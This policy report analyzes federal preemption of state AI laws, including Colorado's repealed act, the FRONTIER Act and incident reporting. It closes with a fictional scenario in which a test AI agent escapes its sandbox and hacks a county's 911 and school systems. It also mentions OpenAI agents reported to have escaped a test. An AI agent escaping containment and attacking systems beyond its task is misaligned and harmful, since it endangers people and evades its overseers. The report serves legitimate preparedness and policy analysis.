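Congress also chooses how far states can go beyond a federal rule. States can set a minimum wage higher than the federal one, but they can't add to the requirements in the federal meat inspection law. In 2012 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down California's rules for how slaughterhouses handle pigs that can't walk because they did so. A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute does not override, and much of the argument over the current AI bills is about which laws to list.

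The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, explains that a moratorium, by contrast, pauses state authority for a limited time and need not replace it with a federal standard.

The president cannot preempt state law with an executive order, which directs federal agencies and leaves state statutes in force. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given it that power, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The president can ask Congress for a preemption statute, attach conditions to some federal grants, and order the Justice Department to sue a state.

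### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required both the software's developers and the companies using it to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A large property company that used such software to screen tenants, for example, would also have needed a risk management program and a yearly impact assessment, and would have had to give rejected applicants an explanation and a chance to appeal.

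The law would also have required companies to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their software had discriminated. Most other state AI laws give officials no way to learn of this kind of harm, which applicants can rarely detect.

Polis signed the law despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators tried to amend it in 2025 and failed, so they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

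### The lawsuits and the replacement

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to stop the law. It argued mainly that Colorado would force its chatbot, Grok, to reflect the state's views on fairness, in violation of the First Amendment. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by pushing companies to treat people differently by race or sex to avoid unequal results. The department did not base its case on preemption because Congress had passed no AI statute that could preempt Colorado's.

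On April 27 the court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The order probably changed little in practice. Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. No court decided whether the law was constitutional.

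Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law covers only automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Its main duties concern transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law eliminates the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk programs and the yearly assessments. The 90-day report depended on that duty and appears to have been eliminated too.

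The Denver property company would still have to tell applicants about the software, but it could wait for someone to complain before checking whether the software was fair. One provision is stronger than before. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the new law voids contract clauses that make one party pay for another's discrimination, so a software vendor can't use one to shift that cost to a hospital or school district. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit, still pending when Polis signed, delays it.

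### Whether the pressure changed the law

The suits came too late to be the main cause. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been working on revisions since 2024. A working group that Polis convened had proposed a replacement in March, before xAI sued. Technology companies and local employers had objected to the original from the start, and Polis had doubts about it too. The replacement passed with support from both parties. The June 30 deadline forced a decision, because businesses would otherwise have had to comply with a law that its sponsors wanted to rewrite.

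Federal pressure probably still had some effect. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws criticized Colorado's by name, and legislators deciding in May whether to hold out for stronger terms knew the state might have to defend the old law against both xAI and the Justice Department.

New York, Washington, Oregon and Illinois all enacted AI laws after Trump signed the order. Colorado was probably more willing to retreat because its law imposed costs on thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, who could lobby against it at home, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of very large developers.

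### The moratorium and the president's order

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of President Trump's main budget bill. According to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, it would have displaced state and local laws meant to reduce bias, ensure accuracy or promote transparency. Hung (2026) uses Portland's limits on facial recognition to show how a ten-year ban could keep local governments from making their own choices while Congress offered no rule of its own.

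Attorneys general, state legislators, consumer groups and some Republicans opposed the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the bill. House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill but dropped the idea for lack of support.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their money from a $42 billion broadband program that Congress created in 2021, but only the funds left over after they had paid to build networks, perhaps $20 billion in all. A state could challenge the loss by arguing that Congress, which sets the terms of federal grants, never made AI policy one of them. But a governor with rural counties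 waiting for service might prefer not to risk a lawsuit.

The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The commission proposed a statement in July 2026. The theory is that a company cannot change an accurate answer to satisfy a state without misleading its users. This argument might have been somewhat persuasive against Colorado's 2024 act, but it has almost nothing to do with incident reporting. A policy statement also does not bind courts, and the federal statute has no clause that expressly preempts state consumer protection laws, such as the one Florida is using against OpenAI.

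In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a ban on state regulation of AI development. The framework would leave in place general laws on fraud and child protection, and states' rules for their own use of AI. It would also bar states from penalizing a developer for a crime that someone else commits with its model. That provision could defeat Florida's claim against OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University.

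### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as laws the draft would "federalize", meaning replace with federal rules modeled on them. The draft would also have preempted California's law on disclosing training data, without creating an equivalent federal duty for smaller developers. State laws on how companies deploy or use AI would have survived, as would ordinary lawsuits over defective products.

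Trahan's office called the arrangement "cooperative federalism" and compared it to the Clean Air Act and to COPPA, the children's privacy law. The COPPA comparison is fair because that law also sets one national standard that state attorneys general can enforce. The Clean Air Act is a poor match because it generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants, while the draft would have barred them from setting stricter rules for AI developers. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* likewise said the draft would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling.

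The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, recommended against passing the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its introduction date as July 23 and shows three sponsors from each party. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

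The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably have covered the incident, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if no one is hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each day of a violation, such as a late report, could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The bill is stronger than California's law on all these points, and its definition is broader than New York's.

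State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue to enforce the rules. But if the US attorney general sued, a state could not file its own suit over the same violation, and a state suit already under way would have to stop. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore stop a state's case by filing a weaker one. Only attorneys general could opt in, so Cal OES and New York's DIGIT would depend on their attorneys general to pass the reports on.

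The preemption clause in Section 9(b) bars states and their political subdivisions, such as counties and cities, from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A state could argue that a duty already in its law is not "new". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) contradicts that reading, since it names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as the clause's targets. Judges don't have to follow a sponsor's summary, but Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new" from the clause.

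Section 9(c) preserves four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI. States have used laws of each kind in the incidents so far, but the section's wording leaves several gaps.

The ban on incident reporting is broader than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not anything catastrophic is at stake, and its definition of a developer has no minimum size. The ban might block a state law requiring chatbot companies to warn police about dangerous adult users, because companies like OpenAI both build and deploy their models. It might also block the yearly count of crisis referrals that California's SB 243 requires, at least for adults. A company that only licenses someone else's model would not count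 as a developer, so it would still have to comply with these state requirements.

The purchasing clause covers "State governments" but doesn't mention local ones, which creates a smaller problem for school districts. A district could still refuse to buy gun detection software, and could probably require reporting in its contract, since vendors accept contract terms voluntarily. A state law requiring every such vendor to report false alerts to school districts would be harder to defend. Adding "and political subdivisions" to the clause would remove most of the doubt.

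The bill's timing also needs work because Section 9 sets no later start date. The ban on state reporting rules would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open a federal reporting channel. If the president signed on January 20, 2027, the channel might not open until July 19, and until then no government could be sure of receiving a report. The bill's preemption clause also has no expiration date, unlike the one in the June draft.

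In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the bill's preemption clause and added that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. In a release collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

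### Proposals since the summer

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI models and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On September 16, a bipartisan group publicly urged House leaders to act, according to the title of a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

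Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Anthropic had also written a bill, which Politico published on October 16 after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no license and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop a model first, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and the company would have to challenge the order afterwards, which is a large difference in an emergency. Safety advocates called Anthropic's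 bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, in wording that the company conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

On November 19, Trahan put forward a version of her bill for the House floor. Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December.

### What each text would leave to the states

The table compares how four proposals would treat the five powers that states and school districts have relied on most or want to have. It uses the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July and omits Anthropic's bill because the company is rewriting the relevant clause.

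| Response power | House moratorium (2025) | White House framework (March 2026) | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to the state | Blocked for ten years | Probably blocked | State laws replaced; attorneys general can opt in to federal reports | State laws replaced; attorneys general can opt in to federal reports |
| Attorney general suits under general law | Survive if the law treats AI like comparable products | Survive, except penalties for a third party's crime | Survive | Survive |
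| Chatbot rules for minors | Mostly blocked | General child protection laws survive; rules written for AI are in doubt | Survive | Survive |
| School purchasing | Unclear | Survives | Probably survives | Mostly survives, but the clause omits local governments |
| Emergency shutdown by a state | Blocked if the power is specific to AI | Probably blocked | Doubtful for a model still in development | Not mentioned in the ban; open to challenge |

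The attorney general's power would survive federal preemption best, but it is the slowest. California's suit against OpenAI could continue under the FRONTIER Act because the suit rests on old, general laws. If federal law displaced SB 53, the state would probably lose one argument, that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaking the safety framework SB 53 requires.

The shutdown row is the hardest to fill in. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act makes the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and it does not mention governors. Shutdown orders are also not among the three areas closed to states. California could argue that the bill leaves room for the kill switch that Governor Newsom wants. OpenAI could respond that a governor's order would undermine the careful procedure Congress designed, with a hearing, time limits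 and review by one federal court in Washington. A judge might accept this conflict preemption argument. California also proposes that companies prove to outside testers in advance that a shutdown would work, which looks like the outside verification that section 9 reserves to the federal government.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule often start with the cost of complying with different state laws. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, favored the FRONTIER Act's uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork". The cost argument applies most strongly to laws like Colorado's first one. If twenty states each required a separate yearly assessment costing $10,000, a regional hospital would spend $200,000 a year on a single piece of software. But the FRONTIER Act would have little effect on such laws,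 because it mostly addresses catastrophic risk. It would mainly reduce costs for developers with billions of dollars, for whom complying with three similar frontier laws is a minor expense.

Conflicting duties would be a better reason for preemption than cost if there were many of them. A company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both New York and California, so their different deadlines are a nuisance but don't conflict. A conflict would arise if one state required a company to keep a user's chats as evidence and another required it to delete them. States usually write exceptions to avoid this, and courts can resolve the remaining cases.

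A more serious objection is that one state can govern people in other states who can't vote for its legislators. An essay in Lawfare points out that AI companies don't train a separate model for each state, so a state rule that changes training changes the model everyone gets. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier also urged limits on states that regulate beyond their borders (Frazier). The objection holds for rules on how companies train models, and Congress has good reason to set those itself. A duty to report an incident is different because it doesn't change the model that people in other states use.

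Expertise is also a reason to prefer a federal office, because fifty state offices can't all hire the few people able to judge these incidents. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, which now has about $15 million. The counterargument is that one office's mistake can affect the whole country. Trahan's office defended shared enforcement on similar grounds, saying it would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

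The federal government has the stronger claim to authority over national security. Only it can respond to a foreign government that steals a model's weights, and some details of an attack will be classified. But if an AI agent breaks into a county hospital's network, the county needs the agent's IP addresses and the developer's name, and there is usually little reason to keep either from the victim. A federal law could put the federal government in charge of the investigation and still require it to warn the state within hours.

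### The case for state power

California, New York and Illinois all enacted reporting laws for frontier developers within about ten months, while Congress has passed none. But states' speed has also led to mistakes. Colorado delayed its first law and then repealed it before it took effect, and California's definition of an incident did not cover the first major AI break-in. A state can correct a mistake in one legislative session, but if Congress made the same mistake in a law that barred states from setting stricter rules, they would have to wait for Congress to fix it.

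The FRONTIER Act addresses an objection to the moratorium, which would have put nothing in place of the state laws. Its incident-reporting definition is better than any state's, and a state emergency manager who cared only about hearing of the next break-in might reasonably prefer the Act if the reports reached her. The sponsors could make it safer for states by letting emergency offices opt in alongside attorneys general and delaying the ban until the federal channel opens.

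The argument for letting states experiment is that the rest of the country learns which rules work. So far the frontier laws have been a weak experiment because, apart from Illinois's audits, they are so similar. CSIS finds that the state bills that have become law are the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, so preemption now would freeze the rules before states had tried much. Chatbot laws vary more, especially in who can enforce them. In a few years, if someone collects the results, that difference may show whether state penalties or private lawsuits make companies behave better. The July bill's savings clauses would let that comparison continue, apart from their possible effect on a few reporting duties.

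Congress could therefore reasonably take over rules on how companies build and test models, while letting states keep their general laws and their rules for children and guaranteeing them a copy of every report. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this than any earlier proposal.

### What the new Congress may change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends on January 3, the bill will die and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

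Congress now looks very unlikely to ban state AI laws without setting federal rules in return, since almost every senator rejected such a ban when Republicans controlled the chamber. Democrats disagree about the alternative. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted a bipartisan compromise and others who wanted sweeping regulation. Representative Ted Lieu of California sits on the House Democrats' panel that was choosing policies for a possible majority. The new majority could make the federal reporting rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so that states could add to them.

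President Trump could veto that, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Any law that passes will probably have to give the White House some preemption and give Democrats stronger federal rules, which is roughly the bargain Obernolte and Trahan have been negotiating.

The new majority cannot repeal Executive Order 14365 by itself either, so the Justice Department can keep suing states. Congress could bar the administration from spending money on those suits or withholding broadband funds, most easily in a spending bill the president needs to sign. Meanwhile, the state laws stay in force. New York's and Illinois's reporting rules and Colorado's replacement act are due to take effect on January 1, two days before the new members' terms begin.

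## A worked scenario: the first 72 hours of an AI attack on a county

The attack, the county, the AI developer and the people in this scenario are fictional, but the laws are real. The attack happens in February 2027, when New York's RAISE Act will be in force. The scenario runs twice, once in New York, where AI developers will have to report serious incidents, and once in Ohio, which has no such law.

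A developer in California is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent gets out of the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Without being told to, it breaks into the network of a county with 90,000 residents. The break-in disrupts the software that 911 dispatchers use to send ambulances, and the agent copies files from a server that the county shares with its school district.

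The tables label each step. "Law" means a binding rule requires the step or authorizes officials to take it. "Practice" means governments already do it by custom, and "proposal" means someone has recommended it or a rule is still pending.

### Hours 0 to 4

At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, February 9, the dispatch screens freeze. Dispatchers switch to radios and paper cards. An hour later an ambulance goes to the wrong address and reaches a stroke patient 14 minutes late. By 5 a.m. the county's technology director has found signs of an intruder and disconnected the county from the internet. This cuts the agent off from the county's systems, but the agent is still running and can attack somebody else.

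At this point the dispatchers know that their software has failed, and the technology director knows that someone broke in. None of them has reason to suspect an AI test, and the developer doesn't know that its agent has escaped.

| Step | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch by radio and paper, and send overflow calls to a neighboring county | Dispatch supervisor | Practice |
| Disconnect the county's network | Technology director | Practice |
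| Report a suspected breach of police databases within one hour | Sheriff's staff | Law, as a condition of access to FBI records |
| Call the state cyber center and the FBI | County emergency manager | Practice this early; state deadlines come later |
| Ask AI companies whether one of their agents is responsible | Nobody has this job | Proposal |

The technology director has the hardest decision, because disconnecting the network also stops services that still work. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that the federal cybersecurity agency issued guidance on this in early December. Three hours is a slow response to an AI agent, but it would be a good one for a county with one technician on call.

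The county has almost no urgent legal duty to tell outsiders. A county in New York has 72 hours to report a cyberattack to the state, and one in Ohio has seven days. Its insurance policy probably requires a prompt call too. If the county also reports to CISA, it will use a form that the agency revised in November. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the form asks whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. None of those categories is specific to an AI agent acting on its own, so the county would probably choose "hacking".

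### Hours 4 to 24

At 11 a.m. a second county sees similar activity, and the state cyber center connects the two cases. Its analysts may begin to suspect an AI agent acting on its own, because the intruder worked very fast and hasn't asked for money. A criminal using an AI agent would look much the same, though.

At 10 p.m., in hour 20, an engineer at the developer notices that the agent has been contacting outside computers and stops the test. By midnight her colleagues have worked out what happened by matching one of the addresses to the county and finding a local news story about the late ambulance, but the county still doesn't know.

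| Step | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a local emergency | County executive | Law gives the power; using it is a choice |
| Declare a state emergency and activate the National Guard | Governor | Law gives the power; using it is a choice |
| Request specialists from other states | Governor's emergency office | Law gives the power, after a governor's declaration |
| Warn other counties | State cyber center | Practice |
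| Stop the agent and tell its victims | Developer | Voluntary federal guidance |

A local declaration helps the county buy equipment without the usual bidding and shows the state that the county needs help. The governor's declaration has more force. In New York, the governor can direct state agencies to help and can suspend, for up to 30 days at a time, laws that would slow the response. New York's disaster law lists a "cyber event" among the causes of a disaster, so there would be little legal dispute over whether the attack qualifies.

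The governor's declaration also lets the state use the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), under which states lend each other people and equipment. Congress approved it in 1996 and every state has joined. It covers technological hazards and man-made disasters, so it applies even though no criminal is behind the attack. A governor can make the request by phone and confirm it in writing within 30 days. The state that receives help pays for it unless the lending state waives the bill, and it accepts legal responsibility for mistakes the visiting workers make in good faith.

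EMAC has two weaknesses here. A state may keep its specialists at home if it needs them, and neighboring states will worry about their own networks after a second county is hit. The compact's drafters also had in mind workers who travel to a disaster. Some of its protections apply to workers "within" the receiving state and may not cover an analyst who studies the county's files from her desk in Michigan, so the two states should write her legal status into their agreement.

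These powers don't extend to the developer, so a governor can send 20 specialists to the county courthouse but can't order a company in California to check its test logs.

### Hours 24 to 72

On Wednesday morning, in hour 30, the school district finds that someone copied student files, including Social Security numbers and counselors' notes. FBI agents and state analysts trace the traffic to servers rented from a cloud company. By Thursday, dispatch is running again from a clean backup, but most county offices are still offline.

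| Step | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order the cloud company to preserve its records | Sheriff, state police or FBI | Law: the company must comply |
| Send the developer a preservation letter | Attorney general or county attorney | Practice, once they know its name |
| Report the attack to the state | County | Law: 72 hours in New York, seven days in Ohio |
| Report the attack to CISA | County | Proposal: the federal rule is pending |
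| Tell parents about the stolen records | School district | Law, but the deadlines are weeks away |

Police can order a cloud company to preserve records for 90 days, just as they can a social media platform, and can extend the order for another 90 days while they seek a warrant. The order might not bind the developer, because the statute covers companies that store or carry other people's communications, and these are the developer's records of its own test.

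The attorney general would therefore send the developer an ordinary preservation letter. It isn't an order either, but it makes destroying evidence risky, as did the letter that Iowa's coalition sent OpenAI. The letter should list the agent's instructions, commands and written reasoning, the monitoring alerts, and staff messages showing when anyone first noticed the escape. It should also cover the children's files, which investigators need a copy of but the families want deleted. The developer could keep one sealed copy and delete the rest, and it should promise not to train any model on logs that contain them.

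Every state has a data breach law, but New York's and Ohio's would treat the school records differently. Under New York's special rules for student data, the district must tell the state education department within 10 days, by February 20, and parents within 60 days, by April 11, although police can ask it to wait. Ohio requires local governments to give notice within 45 days, by March 27, but only if the breach creates a material risk of identity theft or fraud. A county lawyer in Ohio could argue that no such risk exists because no criminal took the files. The counselors' notes wouldn't trigger Ohio's law in any case, since it covers Social Security numbers and similar identifiers. The federal student privacy law doesn't require schools to notify parents of a breach.

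The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will eventually require another report. Covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino reports that the final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

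The proposed rule would cover counties with at least 50,000 residents and school districts with at least 1,000 students, so this county would have until 5 a.m. on Friday, hour 75, to report. Those thresholds could change, since many commenters wanted a narrower rule. CISA took more comments at town halls in June, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) examines them for signs of what the agency may revise. CIRCIA exempts state and local governments from its subpoenas and penalties, so the county would face little consequence for reporting late. The rule wouldn't identify the attacker, because the victim has the duty to report.

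### What New York learns sooner than Ohio

Suppose that the developer does only what the law requires. The table compares what each state would know, and when.

| What the state needs to know | New York | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| That a county is under attack | By hour 4, from the county | By hour 4, from the county |
| Whom to call at the large AI developers | Before the attack, from their registrations | Has to find out |
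| Which developer's agent did it | Hour 46 or hour 94, if the law applies | No deadline |
| What the agent did | A short statement in the developer's report | Nothing from the developer |
| The agent's logs | Only by asking or through legal process | Only by asking or through legal process |

New York gives the developer 72 hours to report, starting when it has reason to believe that a reportable incident occurred. That is hour 22 at the earliest, so the report isn't due until hour 94, 22 hours after the scenario ends. If the developer saw an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to warn someone by hour 46. Its lawyers could argue that the danger ended when the engineer stopped the agent, although the county was still using paper cards to dispatch ambulances. Even a prompt warning could go to the FBI or a sheriff instead of a state office.

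The developer might also conclude that it has nothing to report. A loss of control is reportable in New York only if it causes death or bodily injury, and doctors may not know for weeks whether the 14-minute delay made the man's stroke worse. If every ambulance had arrived on time, the company could decide that an attack on a 911 center fell below the threshold. It could also argue that its model never operated in New York.

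If the law applies, New York learns the developer's name and the few facts that a report must contain. The name is the most valuable part because it lets the attorney general send the developer a preservation letter two to four days into the attack. Ohio's attorney general couldn't write to the developer until the FBI, the cloud company or a reporter identified it. California would get its own report by February 25, but SB 53 doesn't clearly let Cal OES send it to another state. The report could go to the federal government, which might tell Ohio.

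New York could gain more from the three contacts that each large developer must name when it registers. If the state cyber center suspected an AI agent by the time offices opened on Tuesday, it could ask the office that keeps the list to call every contact. If the agent's developer found it by 11 a.m., the attack would end 11 hours earlier and the second county might escape it. No law requires New York to make those calls or the contacts to answer at night.

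The two states would differ less if the developer acted responsibly. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the term the administration now prefers for AI. The ten practices include preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. A developer that followed them would phone the county soon after midnight on Wednesday in either state.

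The practices are voluntary, however, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims exposed. The criticism is fair for this county, which can't force the developer to call and may not know to expect one.

### Whether either state could stop the agent

Neither state could order the developer to stop the agent without going to court. California's shutdown power is still only a proposal, and New York's law has nothing like it. An attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order, and a court in either state would probably have jurisdiction over a company whose agent had damaged a county there. But she would have to know which company to name, and the judge would want some evidence. In this scenario the engineer stops the agent at hour 20, before lawyers in either state could have identified the company.

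The federal guidance leaves the decision with the developer too. The agencies recommend "shut down policies" that set in advance when to take a test offline, and they want senior executives involved in decisions to pause or restart (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A state could ask developers for copies of those policies now, so that it at least knows who can stop a test at night.

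### What governments have rehearsed

Neither the federal government nor any state appears to have published findings from an exercise on an AI-caused incident with no human attacker. The exercises they have described tested other scenarios.

CISA ran the federal government's first AI exercise with industry on June 13, 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). CISA used the exercise to prepare a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (May 2026), a presentation for the federal standards agency NIST, separated such attacks from "AI-induced incidents", in which the AI system causes the harm. They planned guidance on both. The White House had also asked NIST to help equip response teams with "fly-away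 kits", portable gear a team takes to a victim.

Military exercises in 2026 dealt mainly with power supplies. The National Guard's Cyber Shield exercise simulated an attack on electrical infrastructure, and the Virginia National Guard described a hydroelectric scenario that included local and state agencies. The Army held an AI exercise at the Pentagon in April with 14 technology and security executives, but its aim was to speed up defenders' use of AI agents, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026).

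The largest national exercise, CISA's Cyber Storm, was planned to involve about 2,000 people in fall 2026. HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* mentions AI among the current risks but gives no scenario or results for this round. In the 2024 round, a simulated attacker disrupted food supplies.

The closest match to this scenario is an exercise that RAND, a research organization, ran four times. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants acted as the president's national security advisers and responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent, so their first need was to find the source quickly. They also gave priority to rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure,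 and a detailed plan written beforehand.

RAND's European arm and its partners ran three more exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a fictional AI model. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that the governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Without agreed thresholds, officials spent their time debating whether they had a crisis. They also thought that specific advice to the most exposed organizations would help more than a broad public warning. At hour 9, a state cyber center could apply this by telling other counties what to look for.

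### Which missing capability matters most

A state preparing for this attack could spend money on four things it mostly lacks: contacts at AI companies, staff who can read an AI model's logs, exercises, and the authority to order a shutdown.

The most relevant research is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, which examines what a government would need across many possible crises instead of predicting the most likely one. The team wrote 28 scenarios covering loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and concentration of power. They judged whether each government capability would apply, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and how much it would help. Coordination ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried. They recommend two low-cost steps: naming a lead institution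 for each kind of crisis in advance, and checking which relationships with AI labs and vendors already exist.

The same data also give some support to shutdown authority. By the team's count, containing an AI system already in use could change the course of a crisis in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilizing institutions could do so in 4%. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a government with only some of them may effectively have none. If the county's attack were that severe, this would be a strong argument against starting with a list of phone numbers.

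The attack in this scenario is much smaller, and the company is willing to stop its agent. The pilot is also tentative, because the team did the ratings itself, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and had national governments in mind. Its result on coordination is still plausible for a state, because it fits what happened in July, when OpenAI heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. As an AI company, Hugging Face would have known how to reach OpenAI, but a county technology director probably wouldn't.

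Contacts therefore matter most in the first 72 hours. In the New York version, they could end the attack 11 hours sooner. Shutdown authority would save no time here, but it would matter a great deal if a company refused to act or couldn't be trusted to.

Staff who can read model logs come second. They can't help until the developer hands over the logs, but then the county depends on them to learn which passwords the agent took and whether it left a way back in. Without them, the state has to accept the developer's account, as the officials in the European exercises did. Few states could hire such people, so sharing a small team makes more sense, perhaps through EMAC or a federal fly-away kit.

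Exercises rank third because they mostly reveal that the other capabilities are missing. They are cheap enough that a state shouldn't have to choose between them and the other capabilities. A governor's staff could run this scenario in an afternoon and find out whether anyone answers the numbers on New York's list. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports similar priorities from a survey of more than 20 experts. The survey ranks sharing incident information second in importance among AI security measures and response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness, although some of its organizers sell AI security services.

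Developers need emergency contacts for governments, just as governments need them for developers. At midnight on Tuesday, the developer's staff have found a county's address in their logs but don't know whom to call. Each state could publish one phone number for AI incidents, have its emergency watch center answer it day and night, and send it to every developer that registers in New York.
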